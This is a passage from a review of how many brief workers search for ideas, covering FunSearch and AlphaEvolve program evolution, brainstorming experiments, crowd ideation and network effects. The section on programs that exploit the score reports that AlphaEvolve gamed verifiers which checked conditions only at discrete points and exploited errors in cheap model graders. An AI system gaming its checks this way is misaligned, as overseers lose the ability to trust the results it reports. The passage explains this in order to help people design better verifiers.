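The main example is the cap set problem. It concerns lists of n numbers, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the lists (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3). The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n. Mathematicians know the answer only up to n = 6.

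The user writes a fixed program, called the skeleton, that starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. The workers write only the function that assigns the priorities. Any function that runs therefore produces a valid cap set, and its score is the size of that set. The search then repeats five steps.

1. The database picks two stored functions, favouring those with high scores.
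2. The software puts them into a prompt in ascending order of score, named "priority_v0" and "priority_v1", and adds the heading of an empty function named "priority_v2".
3. The model fills in the empty function. Each prompt goes to the model four times.
4. A verifier runs each new function, with a limit of 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory in the cap set search.
5. If the function works and doesn't simply call an older version, the database stores it with its scores. Otherwise the software discards it.

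Each worker receives two functions, the second at least as good as the first, and writes a third. It isn't told how many attempts came before or which ones failed. Typically 15 programs request functions from the model while about 150 verifiers test them, and none has to wait for the others.

This works partly because a program is much shorter than the object it describes. On a related problem, FunSearch found a program a few lines long that generates a set of 237,984 lists, which is too many for any worker to read in a short session.

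### Islands, clusters and resets

If every prompt contained the best program so far, all the workers might soon be varying the same idea. FunSearch therefore splits its database into ten "islands", which start from the same program and develop separately. Each prompt draws both of its functions from one randomly chosen island, and the new function goes back to that island.

Within an island, the database groups functions into clusters that have identical scores on every test. It picks a cluster with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the cluster's overall score, such as the mean, and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), T starts at 0.1, falls steadily towards zero while the island receives 30,000 programs, and then jumps back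 to 0.1.

Suppose the verifier tests each function on n = 1 to 5, and an island holds three clusters.

| Cluster | Cap set sizes for n = 1 to 5 | Mean | Chance at T = 0.1 | Chance at T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9, 20, 40 | 15.0 | 86.7% | 98.2% |
| B | 2, 4, 9, 18, 41 | 14.8 | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| C | 2, 4, 9, 18, 40 | 14.6 | 1.6% | 0.03% |

Cluster B has a lower mean than A but does better at n = 5, so its functions may contain something that A's lack. Clustering also prevents many similar functions from filling the prompts. If C contained 50 functions and the others one each, drawing individual functions by the same formula would pick one from C 45% of the time. Drawing a cluster first keeps this at 1.6%. Within the chosen cluster, the database is more likely to pick shorter functions.

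These settings strongly favor higher-scoring functions. In a search that tests only n = 8, a function whose cap set has one more list than another's is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked first, so most of the diversity must come from the separate islands and the randomness of the model.

Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs have the lowest scores and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This resembles the fresh starts that Tan and colleagues gave their agents, except that the other five islands continue without a reset.

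Good programs spread slowly under this rule. Suppose one surviving island contains a breakthrough program. Each of the five emptied islands copies it with probability 1/5, so on average one does, which doubles the number of islands with the breakthrough. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of them copies it at the first reset. The other surviving islands therefore have at least four more hours to develop different approaches.

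### A cap set of 512

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, while the largest known before had 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, a researcher would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Other problems were easier. In online bin packing, where a program must place items in bins as they arrive, all ten runs beat the two standard methods.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used another problem to test which parts of the design mattered. The task was to find a large "admissible set", which describes how to combine small cap sets into bigger ones. They ran each version of the design five times, with up to about 2.5 million programs per run.

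| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program per prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: every prompt contains only the initial program | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |

Five runs each are too few for these counts alone to show that ten islands are better than one. The average set sizes are more informative, and they fell most without evolution or without the skeleton. Using random edits instead of the model also gave much worse results, even after more than 50 million programs.

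Reproducing such a run of two million programs with an open model would have taken two days and cost about $800 to $1,400. For comparison, Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave the same kind of problem to the constraint solver CP-SAT. They split each problem into 1,024 parts by fixing ten variables in every possible way, and ran the solver on each part for at least 50 hours. Without extra constraints written by hand, CP-SAT solved only the smallest of five problems, while FunSearch solved four. FunSearch solved the fifth after the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of its programs and restricted the search to symmetric sets.

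### What AlphaEvolve changed

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. It uses stronger models, which can do more in each call.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Model calls | Millions | Thousands can be enough |
| Time to test one program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
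| What the prompt contains | Earlier programs | Earlier programs with scores and outputs, instructions, background papers |

The worker usually returns a list of edits to one program, and its prompt includes other programs as inspiration. Because tests can take a lot of computation, the verifier can run easy ones first and harder ones only on programs that pass. The database combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that in its usual form keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

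For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a construction rather than produce one directly. Each program receives the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One slow model call can then lead to millions of quick trials. The final construction often comes from a series of programs, in which early ones make large improvements and later ones make fine adjustments.

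AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this general kind, published by Strassen in 1969, needs 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Google also put some of AlphaEvolve's programs to use. One assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres and keeps an average of 0.7% of their computing capacity from sitting idle.

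Novikov and colleagues tested the system with parts removed on two tasks, running each setting three times. Results were clearly worse when every call started from the same initial program or when the prompts contained no background on the problem. The paper reports these results only as curves. A rough calculation suggests why the database matters. The program behind the matrix results took 15 successive edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of appearing in a call, one call would produce all 15 with probability 10⁻³⁰. With a database that stores each improvement, 15 edits would take about 1,500 calls. But this works only if each edit raises the score by itself, since otherwise the database would not favour the half-finished program.

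### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them, improved on several and fell short on some. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. Sometimes they asked for a program that works for every size of a problem. In this mode, AlphaEvolve found new constructions of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in three, four and five dimensions. These constructions improve only the smaller terms of the best known formulas. For a three-dimensional construction, one AI system wrote a proof and another turned it into a form a computer could check.

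Georgiev and colleagues used one of the simpler problems to measure the effect of running more workers at once. Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the best published bound much sooner than runs with two, but needed more model calls in total. A worker that starts while others are still busy can't build on what they are about to find.

A small model needed about twice as many calls as a large one on this problem, but its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower, so it would have cost roughly a tenth as much. On a harder problem, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions. However, runs that used only large models could do worse than runs that mixed in some calls to cheaper ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's ideas were worse on average but more varied.

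The prompt's content made a large difference. In a search for small Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve at first found only constructions much worse than the best known. The researchers then added the achievable size to the prompt, without explaining how to reach it, and AlphaEvolve eventually found several constructions of that size. When they wanted a general rule, showing it solutions only for small cases worked better than showing it more data.

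### Sampling and novelty since AlphaEvolve

Later systems try to waste fewer calls. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) changed how the database chooses the program to modify. Each program gets a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with its score, and the software divides this weight by one plus the number of programs workers have already derived from it. A program with a weight of 0.9 and eight descendants gets 0.9/9 = 0.1, while one with a weight of 0.6 and a single descendant gets 0.6/2 = 0.3. The second program is three times as likely to be chosen next, even though its score is lower.

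ShinkaEvolve also checks new programs for novelty before testing them. It converts each program's code into a list of numbers representing its content and compares this list with those of the other programs on the island. If the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. This saves the compute needed to test a near-duplicate, but not the compute used by the model call that wrote it.

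Lange and colleagues tested these changes on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Always modifying the best program worked well at first but soon stalled, while the weighted choice kept improving the results. The similarity check also helped substantially, but the language model's judgment added little to it.

*CORAL* (2026) replaces the single calls with persistent agents, which each have their own workspace and share a verifier and a store of files. The agents decide what to read from the store and what to write to it, much like the agents with a shared log in Park and colleagues' experiments. This removes the fixed sampling rule, but an agent may fail to consult the store or add to it, which can't happen when software assembles every prompt.

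Some of AlphaEvolve's records didn't last long. ShinkaEvolve beat its circle-packing result after testing only 150 programs. Georgiev and colleagues note that later work had improved on some of the results announced in May 2025. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open island-based system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### What happens to failed programs

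FunSearch discards programs that don't run. It stores working programs with low scores but rarely shows them to a worker, and every reset deletes half of the islands. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as returning only top-ranked, correct programs to the database. A worker therefore usually can't tell that another worker has already tried its idea and failed.

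Suppose one in five calls with a certain prompt returns the same broken function. Over 1,000 calls, the verifier runs it 200 times. With a limit of 30 seconds per test, this wastes less than two hours of computing. But a single test in AlphaEvolve can take around 100 hours of computing, so even 20 repeats would waste 2,000 hours. A record of failures is therefore much more useful when each test takes a lot of computing.

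Leaving failures out of the prompt also has an advantage, because the worker then has no failed code to copy. Gumaan found that small models tend to copy a failed call they can see.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) measured how often such searches return to old code. The study used 121 runs of 100 iterations each, from four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that workers added were identical to lines that an earlier worker on the same branch had deleted. This share grew during 118 of the runs. When workers restored a line, they typically did so five iterations after it was deleted.

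This doesn't mean that 30% of the proposals were duplicates, because a program can contain an old line and still be new as a whole. Restoring a deleted line can also be sensible if deleting it was a mistake. However, comparing lines misses duplicates when two workers write the same method in different words.

Pelleriti and colleagues also went back to 36 points where a run had reached a new best score and sent the prompt from each to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs reached a median of 76% of the original score. Workers with the same prompt can therefore produce similar results from different code.

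Few iterations contributed directly to the final result. The median chain from the initial program to the best one was six steps long on mathematical tasks and four on programming tasks. Some of the remaining 90 or so iterations may have helped indirectly, for instance as inspiration in a prompt, but most went into branches that produced nothing useful.

Many edits only adjusted numbers in the code, which an ordinary optimiser can do without a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with such an optimiser, using 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. In one case, the run had ended at 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886. A search could therefore save language model calls by leaving the tuning to an optimiser and asking workers for new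 methods.

It is less clear how much workers gain from stored lessons. ShinkaEvolve periodically summarises recent programs and adds recommendations to the prompt, but the published tests of its components don't cover this feature. GEPA, another of the four systems, relies on written lessons to guide its edits. Pelleriti and colleagues found the same pattern of returning lines in all four, so neither GEPA's lessons nor ShinkaEvolve's novelty check eliminated it. They suggest showing workers what earlier workers deleted from a program, but haven't tested whether this helps.

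### Programs that exploit the score

All of these systems need an automatic score, preferably one that shows small improvements. Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite theorem proving as an example of a task outside FunSearch's scope, because it is unclear how to score a half-finished proof. Sometimes the user can design a more helpful score. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wanted to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the pairs that touch would give no credit for a near miss, and a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better.

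The search favors programs that score well, even when the high score comes from a flaw in the verifier. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit verifiers that checked a condition only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the verifier checks only the two ends. The function (x − 0.5)² − 0.1 passes because it equals 0.15 at both ends, although it falls to −0.1 in the middle. A finer grid makes the gaps between checked points smaller but doesn't eliminate them. AlphaEvolve also exploited errors made by cheap language models used in scoring.

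A score can also be misleading even when the verifier has no bug. The programming contests in Pelleriti and colleagues' data have public tests, which guide the search, and private tests, which decide the contest. For two of the four systems, progress on the public tests did not carry over to the private tests on at least 30% of problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests. Another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

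A shared database makes such errors worse. In FunSearch, a program that gained even one point by exploiting a flaw would dominate the prompts on its island, and later workers would build on it. At each reset, it could also replace legitimate programs on other islands. The islands slow its spread, which gives someone time to notice the flaw if they look at the programs as well as the scores.

Google tested its data centre program on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, and then measured the gain in actual use. In the matrix problem, the verifier rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number before checking the result, so that it wouldn't accept a wrong result because of small numerical errors.

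Designing a good verifier can take far longer than setting up the first run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions.

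## Group brainstorming and crowd ideation experiments

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether people come up with more ideas together or apart. Sessions usually last 10 to 30 minutes, so the participants are about as short-lived as Ought's relay programmers. Their task is simpler because nobody inherits notes and no verifier checks the results. The experiments are therefore evidence about generating branches, but provide little about following them up.

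Brainstorming began with Alex Osborn, an advertising executive. His rules were to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's, and criticise none. He claimed that under these rules the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

Researchers test group brainstorming by comparing a group that talks together with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working alone for the same time. They pool the ideas of the people working alone and remove duplicates. If four people list 20 ideas each and 15 of the 80 are duplicates, the nominal group scores 65.

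Taylor, Berry and Block ran the first such test in 1958, with 12-minute sessions and groups of four. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the talking groups. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups outperformed talking groups in 18 of them, and the other four, all with pairs, found no difference. A 1991 meta-analysis found that talking groups had losses in both quantity and quality. The losses were greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down.

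Most people in North America, Western Europe and Japan mistakenly believe that people brainstorm better in groups than alone, according to Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020) in *Group Creativity*. One explanation, reported in *The Psychologist*, is that a group is always doing something, so its members feel productive even while they contribute nothing. An organiser therefore can't find out which arrangement works better by asking the workers.

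### Free riding, fear of judgment and waiting to speak

Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for the loss. People in groups may try less hard because nobody can tell who contributed what (free riding). They may keep ideas to themselves because they fear what the others will think. Or the loss may come from production blocking, where only one person can speak at a time and the rest have to wait.

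Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment examined free riding. They gave 48 schoolboys 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". They told half the boys that they would assess each boy's own output, and the other half that they would assess only the combined output of four boys.

| Average number of different ideas | Each boy assessed | Four assessed together |
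|---|---|---|
| Talking groups | 32 | 24 |
| Nominal groups | 84 | 65 |

Individual assessment raised output by about a third, so some free riding probably occurred. But the type of assessment accounted for only 8% of the variation in the results, while working alone or together accounted for 83%. Nominal groups also produced more good ideas and more bad ones, because they produced more ideas overall at about the same average quality.

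To test the effect of fear of judgment, Diehl and Stroebe first had 36 students work alone. Some believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, or that a psychology class would later watch them on video. They produced about 26 ideas per topic, compared with 47 for students who expected neither. This showed that fear of judgment can suppress ideas, but not that it explains why people produce fewer ideas in groups.

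The third experiment therefore created the same fear in both talking groups and nominal groups, whose members work alone. If talking groups do badly because their members already feel judged, frightening the solitary workers should reduce their output to the same level. Their output fell from 92 ideas to 72, but the frightened talking groups produced only 38. The experiment had only two groups in each condition, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

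In the last experiment, Diehl and Stroebe made some students wait to speak even though each sat alone. Four students sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of lights that showed when another student was speaking. In two conditions, students could speak only when all the lights were off. In another, the lights worked but Diehl and Stroebe told the students to ignore them. The topic was how to reduce unemployment in Germany.

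| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Talking group in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | 106 |

Taking turns cut output by about half, even when participants couldn't hear each other. Output did not differ significantly among the three conditions with turn-taking, or between the two without it. Each figure is an average of only three groups, but a larger experiment had a similar result. In *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), 171 students worked in groups of three. Groups with less blocking produced significantly more ideas, while expecting outside evaluation had no significant effect.

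The 1991 meta-analysis favoured social pressures over turn-taking as the explanation. But members of talking groups always have to take turns, so comparing one talking group with another can't show how much turn-taking reduces a group's output. The experiment with the lights varied turn-taking separately, so it could measure that effect.

### Why waiting does so much harm

In the last experiment, talk filled only 73% of the talking groups' sessions, and groups typically ran out of ideas before the end, so a lack of speaking time doesn't explain the loss. Distraction by other people's ideas doesn't explain it either, since students who couldn't hear the others did not do significantly better.

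Diehl and Stroebe suspected that short-term memory was part of the cause, because someone holding on to an idea until she can speak has little room to develop another. They also suggested that a person alone feels obliged to fill the silence, while a group member can relax and let others talk.

Later work developed the first of these suggestions into SIAM, a theory of how people search their memories that is described in *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*. According to SIAM, someone looking for ideas calls up a cluster of related knowledge, then draws several ideas from it in quick succession. A student thinking about unemployment might call up what she knows about training and think of apprenticeships, evening classes and grants for employers. If she has to wait half a minute after "apprenticeships", the cluster may fade before she reaches the other two. She then has to search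 her memory again, and the next wait may interrupt that search too.

This would explain why a delay does more harm than the lost time alone. It also means workers should be able to record an idea as soon as they have it, even if nobody will read it until later. Diehl and Stroebe cite a 1974 experiment in which groups of three produced more when each person wrote down their own ideas instead of dictating them to one member. An append-only file, like those in Park and colleagues' agent teams, lets software agents record their own ideas in the same way.

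### Writing instead of talking

In brainwriting, people write ideas on slips of paper and pass them round or put them in the middle of the table. In electronic brainstorming, they type at the same time and read one another's ideas on a screen. Rietzschel and Nijstad report that the loss disappears with these methods. They also report evidence that people benefit from sharing, producing ideas they probably wouldn't have had alone.

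Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018), in *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, describe a workshop in which writing produced twice as many ideas as talking in a short session. A nominal group has roughly the same advantage over a talking group of four, so the result by itself shows only that writing removes the loss caused by talking in a group. They also point out that people using an electronic system can ignore everyone else's ideas, in which case they are working as a nominal group.

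Diehl and Stroebe cite a 1970 study of groups of five, seven and nine, in which talking groups fell further behind nominal groups as group size increased. This is consistent with blocking, since each person waits longer to speak in a larger group, but free riding also becomes easier.

People who brainstorm in writing don't have to wait their turn, but they need time to read each other's ideas. Suppose everyone writes one idea a minute and takes five seconds to read each idea from someone else. In a group of four, each person would spend 15 seconds of every minute reading. In a group of 13, they would spend the whole minute. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* cites evidence that people produce more when they have fewer ideas to process at a time, so a large group probably needs a limit on how many ideas each member sees.

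Another way to limit reading is to separate it from writing. Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people first develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. Osborn himself had advised working alone, then together, then alone again, though most people who adopted brainstorming forgot this advice.

### The best idea and the average idea

Most of these experiments counted ideas or averaged their quality. But a company choosing a product, or a search with a verifier, needs only one very good idea. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argue that the quality of the chosen idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, how much their quality varies, and how well the group can tell which is best.

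Variation in quality can matter more than the average when an organiser collects many ideas and keeps the best. Suppose every idea from a cautious method scores 6 out of 10, while ideas from a bold method score 9 one time in ten and 4 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. If the organiser asks for a single idea, the cautious method is better. With five ideas, the bold method already has the higher expected best score. With 20, it produces at least one 9 with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so its best idea scores 8.4 on average.

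This assumes that somebody recognises the 9. If the organiser picks an idea at random, the bold method averages 4.5 however many ideas it produces. If the organiser overlooks the 9s half the time and ends up with a 4, the average for 20 ideas is about 6.2, which is hardly better than the cautious method. Variation helps most when a reliable verifier chooses the idea.

Girotra and colleagues tested two ways of organising a group with 44 students from a product design course, who all tried both. Groups of four had 30 minutes to think of sports or dormitory products for students. In the team method they worked together throughout, and in the hybrid method they spent 10 minutes alone and then 20 minutes together. A panel of 41 business students then rated the commercial value of the ideas, and 88 college students rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

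| | Team | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 12 | 28 |
| Average commercial value (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Value of the five best ideas | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Value of the five ideas the group chose | 4.8 | 4.6 |

Working alone for ten minutes more than doubled the number of ideas. The quality gap between the methods was about three times as large for the best five ideas as for the average idea. Part of that follows from having more ideas. If both methods drew ideas from the same bell curve, the best of 28 would be about 2.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 12 about 1.6. Girotra and colleagues found no clear difference between the methods in how much quality varied.

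Most of the advantage disappeared when the groups had to choose among their ideas. The five ideas that hybrid groups picked were worth about as much as their average idea, so their choices were little better than random. On the students' ratings of what they would buy, the hybrid groups' choices did beat the teams', but again they were hardly better than the hybrid groups' own average. The rankings people made alone, before the discussion, predicted the panels' ratings better than either kind of group ranking did.

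Rietzschel and Nijstad report similar results from other experiments, in which groups chose ideas no better than the average of those available and seemed to prefer feasible ideas to original ones. Working alone doesn't remove this bias, because individuals have it too. Rietzschel and Nijstad expect groups to do much better when an answer is demonstrably right once somebody has found it. That applies to searching for a proof or a working program, but not to choosing a product.

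### When other people's ideas help and when they trap

Osborn's argument for groups was that one person's idea prompts another's. Rietzschel and Nijstad cite a 2011 study that supports this, in which groups that actively combined and extended earlier ideas did better than groups that didn't. Somebody else's idea can also bring to mind knowledge that a person would not have thought to search.

Girotra and colleagues found no such benefit. Three judges classified every idea by the type of product, its setting or activity, and its main advantage, then counted how many of these it shared with the idea just before it. Teams built on the previous idea more often, but the resulting ideas were no better and, on one measure, slightly worse. The count is crude because it includes accidental repetitions and misses cases where someone returns to an idea from ten minutes earlier.

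An example can also narrow what people think of next, an effect psychologists call fixation. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) review the evidence in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. Product developers who see existing products first come up with fewer and less novel ideas. In one experiment, people borrowed from examples even after the researchers told them not to. Experts are especially prone to fixation, and it can set in within days when people repeatedly generate ideas on the same subject. One cause is that recalling a few members of a category makes the others harder to recall.

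Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, report that exploring a category of ideas deeply leads to more original ideas. People usually think of the obvious ideas first, so someone who changes subject after three ideas never gets past them. Paulus and colleagues recommend dividing a problem into parts so that each part gets a deeper search. An organiser with many workers can therefore keep each one within a narrow area, as long as the areas differ.

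### Crowds of brief workers online

Online crowd work lets researchers run such experiments with people who stay for only a few minutes and never meet. In 2010, Little and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk describe images, invent company names and transcribe blurred text. They compared a parallel process, in which each worker started from scratch, with an iterative one, in which each worker saw what earlier workers had produced.

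Seeing earlier work raised average quality in all three tasks, though the gain in transcription could have been due to chance. Working in parallel, without seeing earlier work, produced more varied results, which helps when the organiser wants only the best company name. In the transcription task, a bad early guess sometimes misled everyone who came after, while workers who started afresh still had a chance of reading the text correctly.

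Siangliulue and colleagues studied when to show people examples, in an online experiment with 97 participants published in 2015. Participants who could ask for examples had the most novel ideas, and those who received them automatically when they seemed to be stuck had the most ideas. But people who received examples at regular intervals produced fewer ideas than people who saw none. One possible explanation, based on SIAM, is that an example interrupts a run of ideas if it arrives in the middle, but provides a new place to search if it arrives after the run has ended.

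The same group also studied how to choose which examples to show. Nobody can read thousands of ideas in a database to pick a varied set, so Siangliulue and colleagues split the job into very small tasks that asked workers whether idea A was more like B or C. A program used many such answers to build a map with similar ideas close together, then picked examples from distant parts of it. People who saw these examples produced more diverse ideas than people who saw a random selection.

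In a 2016 study, Chan, Dang and Dow added a facilitator to crowd brainstorming. The facilitator watched ideas arrive on a dashboard and sent the crowd short prompts, such as an invitation to imagine a particular situation, but didn't comment on individual workers' ideas. Experienced facilitators increased both the number and the creativity of ideas. Novices made the ideas less creative than they were without a facilitator.

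### When the ideas come from a language model

Members of a nominal group work alone, but each can now ask a language model for ideas. If they all ask the same model, their answers may no longer be independent, even though they never speak to one another.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had people write metaphors. Some wrote without help, some received both a metaphor and an explanation of it from a model, and others had to think of their own metaphor and got the model's help only with the explanation. Dong and Yakura converted each metaphor into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close it was to the average of the others in its pool. Greater closeness means that the pool is less diverse.

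| How people wrote | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Own metaphor, model helps with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| Model suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |

The pool of ideas narrowed when the model supplied them, but hardly changed when the model only helped people express their own. Non-native speakers contributed more varied metaphors than native speakers when both groups thought of their own. When the model made suggestions, the difference between the two groups was too small to detect.

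However, people who received ideas from the model got higher individual creativity ratings. A worker whose pay depends on their own rating therefore has reason to take the model's suggestion, even though the pool of ideas narrows when everyone does. The same thing may be happening in science. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million research papers in which AI tools raised individual researchers' productivity but reduced the range of topics they studied.

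Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the people with three models. They gave the models descriptions of the real participants, including age, education and first language, and had them do the same metaphor-writing task. Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human one, including the pool of people who had received a model's ideas. Having the models write in the participants' own languages and then translate increased diversity, but not to human levels. Raising the temperature lowered the figure only to about 0.50, except with one small model, where it fell further because one word in seven was gibberish.

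### Making separate sessions differ

Deng and colleagues are more optimistic. They give two reasons why ideas from many model sessions resemble one another. The first is that every session draws on the same knowledge. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might suggest an app that plans hikes around bird migration, because much of what she knows is about birds. A model's training also covers birds, but the model starts with the most typical ideas unless it is given a reason to start elsewhere. The second reason is fixation within a session. After suggesting one device with sensors and progress tracking, the model tends to suggest more of them.

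Similarity between sessions and fixation within a session need different remedies. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4o suggested ten fitness products one after another in each session. Giving every session a different ordinary persona, such as a student who loves Zumba, made the ideas differ more between sessions. Deng and colleagues had predicted that ordinary personas would work better than famous innovators, whom a model associates closely with one another. But personas made fixation within a session worse, because the model kept returning to the persona it was given.

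To counter this, they had the model write ten short titles, revise them to differ more from each other, and then expand them into full ideas. Combining personas with revised titles gave the most diverse ideas, more diverse than those of human participants. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiments with newer models, including gpt-5.6-sol, to check that the conclusions didn't depend on GPT-4o.

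Differences in method may explain why these results seem to contradict Dong and Yakura's. Dong and Yakura used personas without the revision step, and the two teams measured diversity differently. Deng and colleagues sorted ideas into categories by meaning, because embeddings also respond to wording. In their example, two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a model's descriptions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71. Dong and Yakura's own data show how wording can affect the measure. When they included the explanations that the model had helped to write, the pool of people's own metaphors also looked less diverse than the pool written without a model. Wording could account for some of the gap between people and simulations, but probably not all of it, since that comparison used the short metaphors alone.

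In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a set of product ideas became much less diverse when a model made each one bolder. Combining the ideas of several models worked better, as did having people guide the exploration of the problem first, so asking a model to be more daring isn't a reliable substitute for either method.

The order also matters when people work with models. Dong and Yakura cite two recent studies in which people kept more of their original ideas if they consulted a model only after thinking alone. The hybrid method follows the same order, but with a group instead of a model.

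## How much workers should see of one another's work

When workers can see one another's attempts, a good solution spreads quickly and others don't have to rediscover it. But everyone may also settle on the first decent solution, much as brainstormers become fixated on an example. An organiser can influence this by deciding whose work each worker sees, when, and how much of it.

### The hare and the tortoise

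*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, a working paper by Lazer and Friedman whose final version appeared in 2007, simulates agents that all work on the same problem. In each round, an agent looks at the solutions of the agents it is linked to. If one is better than its own, the agent copies it. Otherwise it makes a small change to its own solution and keeps the change if the score improves.

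The problem is rugged, which means many mediocre solutions can't be improved by any single small change. For example, suppose a solution consists of three switches. The score is 5 with all off, 3 with one on, 4 with two on and 9 with all three on. An agent with all switches off is stuck, because turning on any one of them lowers its score. An agent with two switches on scores only 4 but is one step from the best solution. If it flips a random switch each round, it has a one in three chance each time of reaching 9.

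If the second agent can see the first one's work, it immediately copies the 5 and gets stuck too. But if that information takes five rounds to arrive, the second agent has an 87% chance of finding the 9 before then.

In an efficient network, information can pass between any two agents in only a few steps. If 100 agents are all linked to one another, everyone sees the best solution after one round. In a ring where each agent sees only its two neighbours, this takes 50 rounds. Lazer and Friedman found that efficient networks did better early on and inefficient ones did better in the long run. Slowing the flow of information likewise worsened early results and improved later ones. An organiser with a tight deadline may therefore prefer the efficient network.

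### Why experiments with people disagree

Mason and Watts tested the idea on people in 2012. Groups of 16 searched a hidden map for the richest spot over 15 rounds, and each person could see the choices and scores of three others. Of the eight networks compared, the efficient ones did better, even though Mason and Watts had designed the map to favour inefficient ones.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, got the opposite result. They ran 16 competitions in which 180 participants tried to improve statistical models. In each move, a participant either changed one variable or copied a neighbour, and adopted only better solutions. In every pair of competitions, the group with the inefficient network found the better top solution and had the better average. These participants followed nearly the same rules as Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents,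 so it isn't surprising that the results agree. Mason and Watts gave people more freedom to decide when to copy.

How people copy one another can determine which network is better. Barkoczi and Galesic, in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated ten networks and reproduced both results. Inefficient networks did better when agents copied the best solution they could see, and efficient ones did better when agents followed the majority. Following the majority may itself slow convergence, since a new solution needs several supporters before others adopt it.

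What workers pass on also matters. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models agents with different skills who can either copy a neighbour's solution or work with the neighbour to find one that neither could reach alone. A fully connected group does best if its members mostly collaborate, while a line of agents does best if they mostly copy. Groups that only copy often do worse than the same agents working independently. In the model, it works better to collaborate first and copy later.

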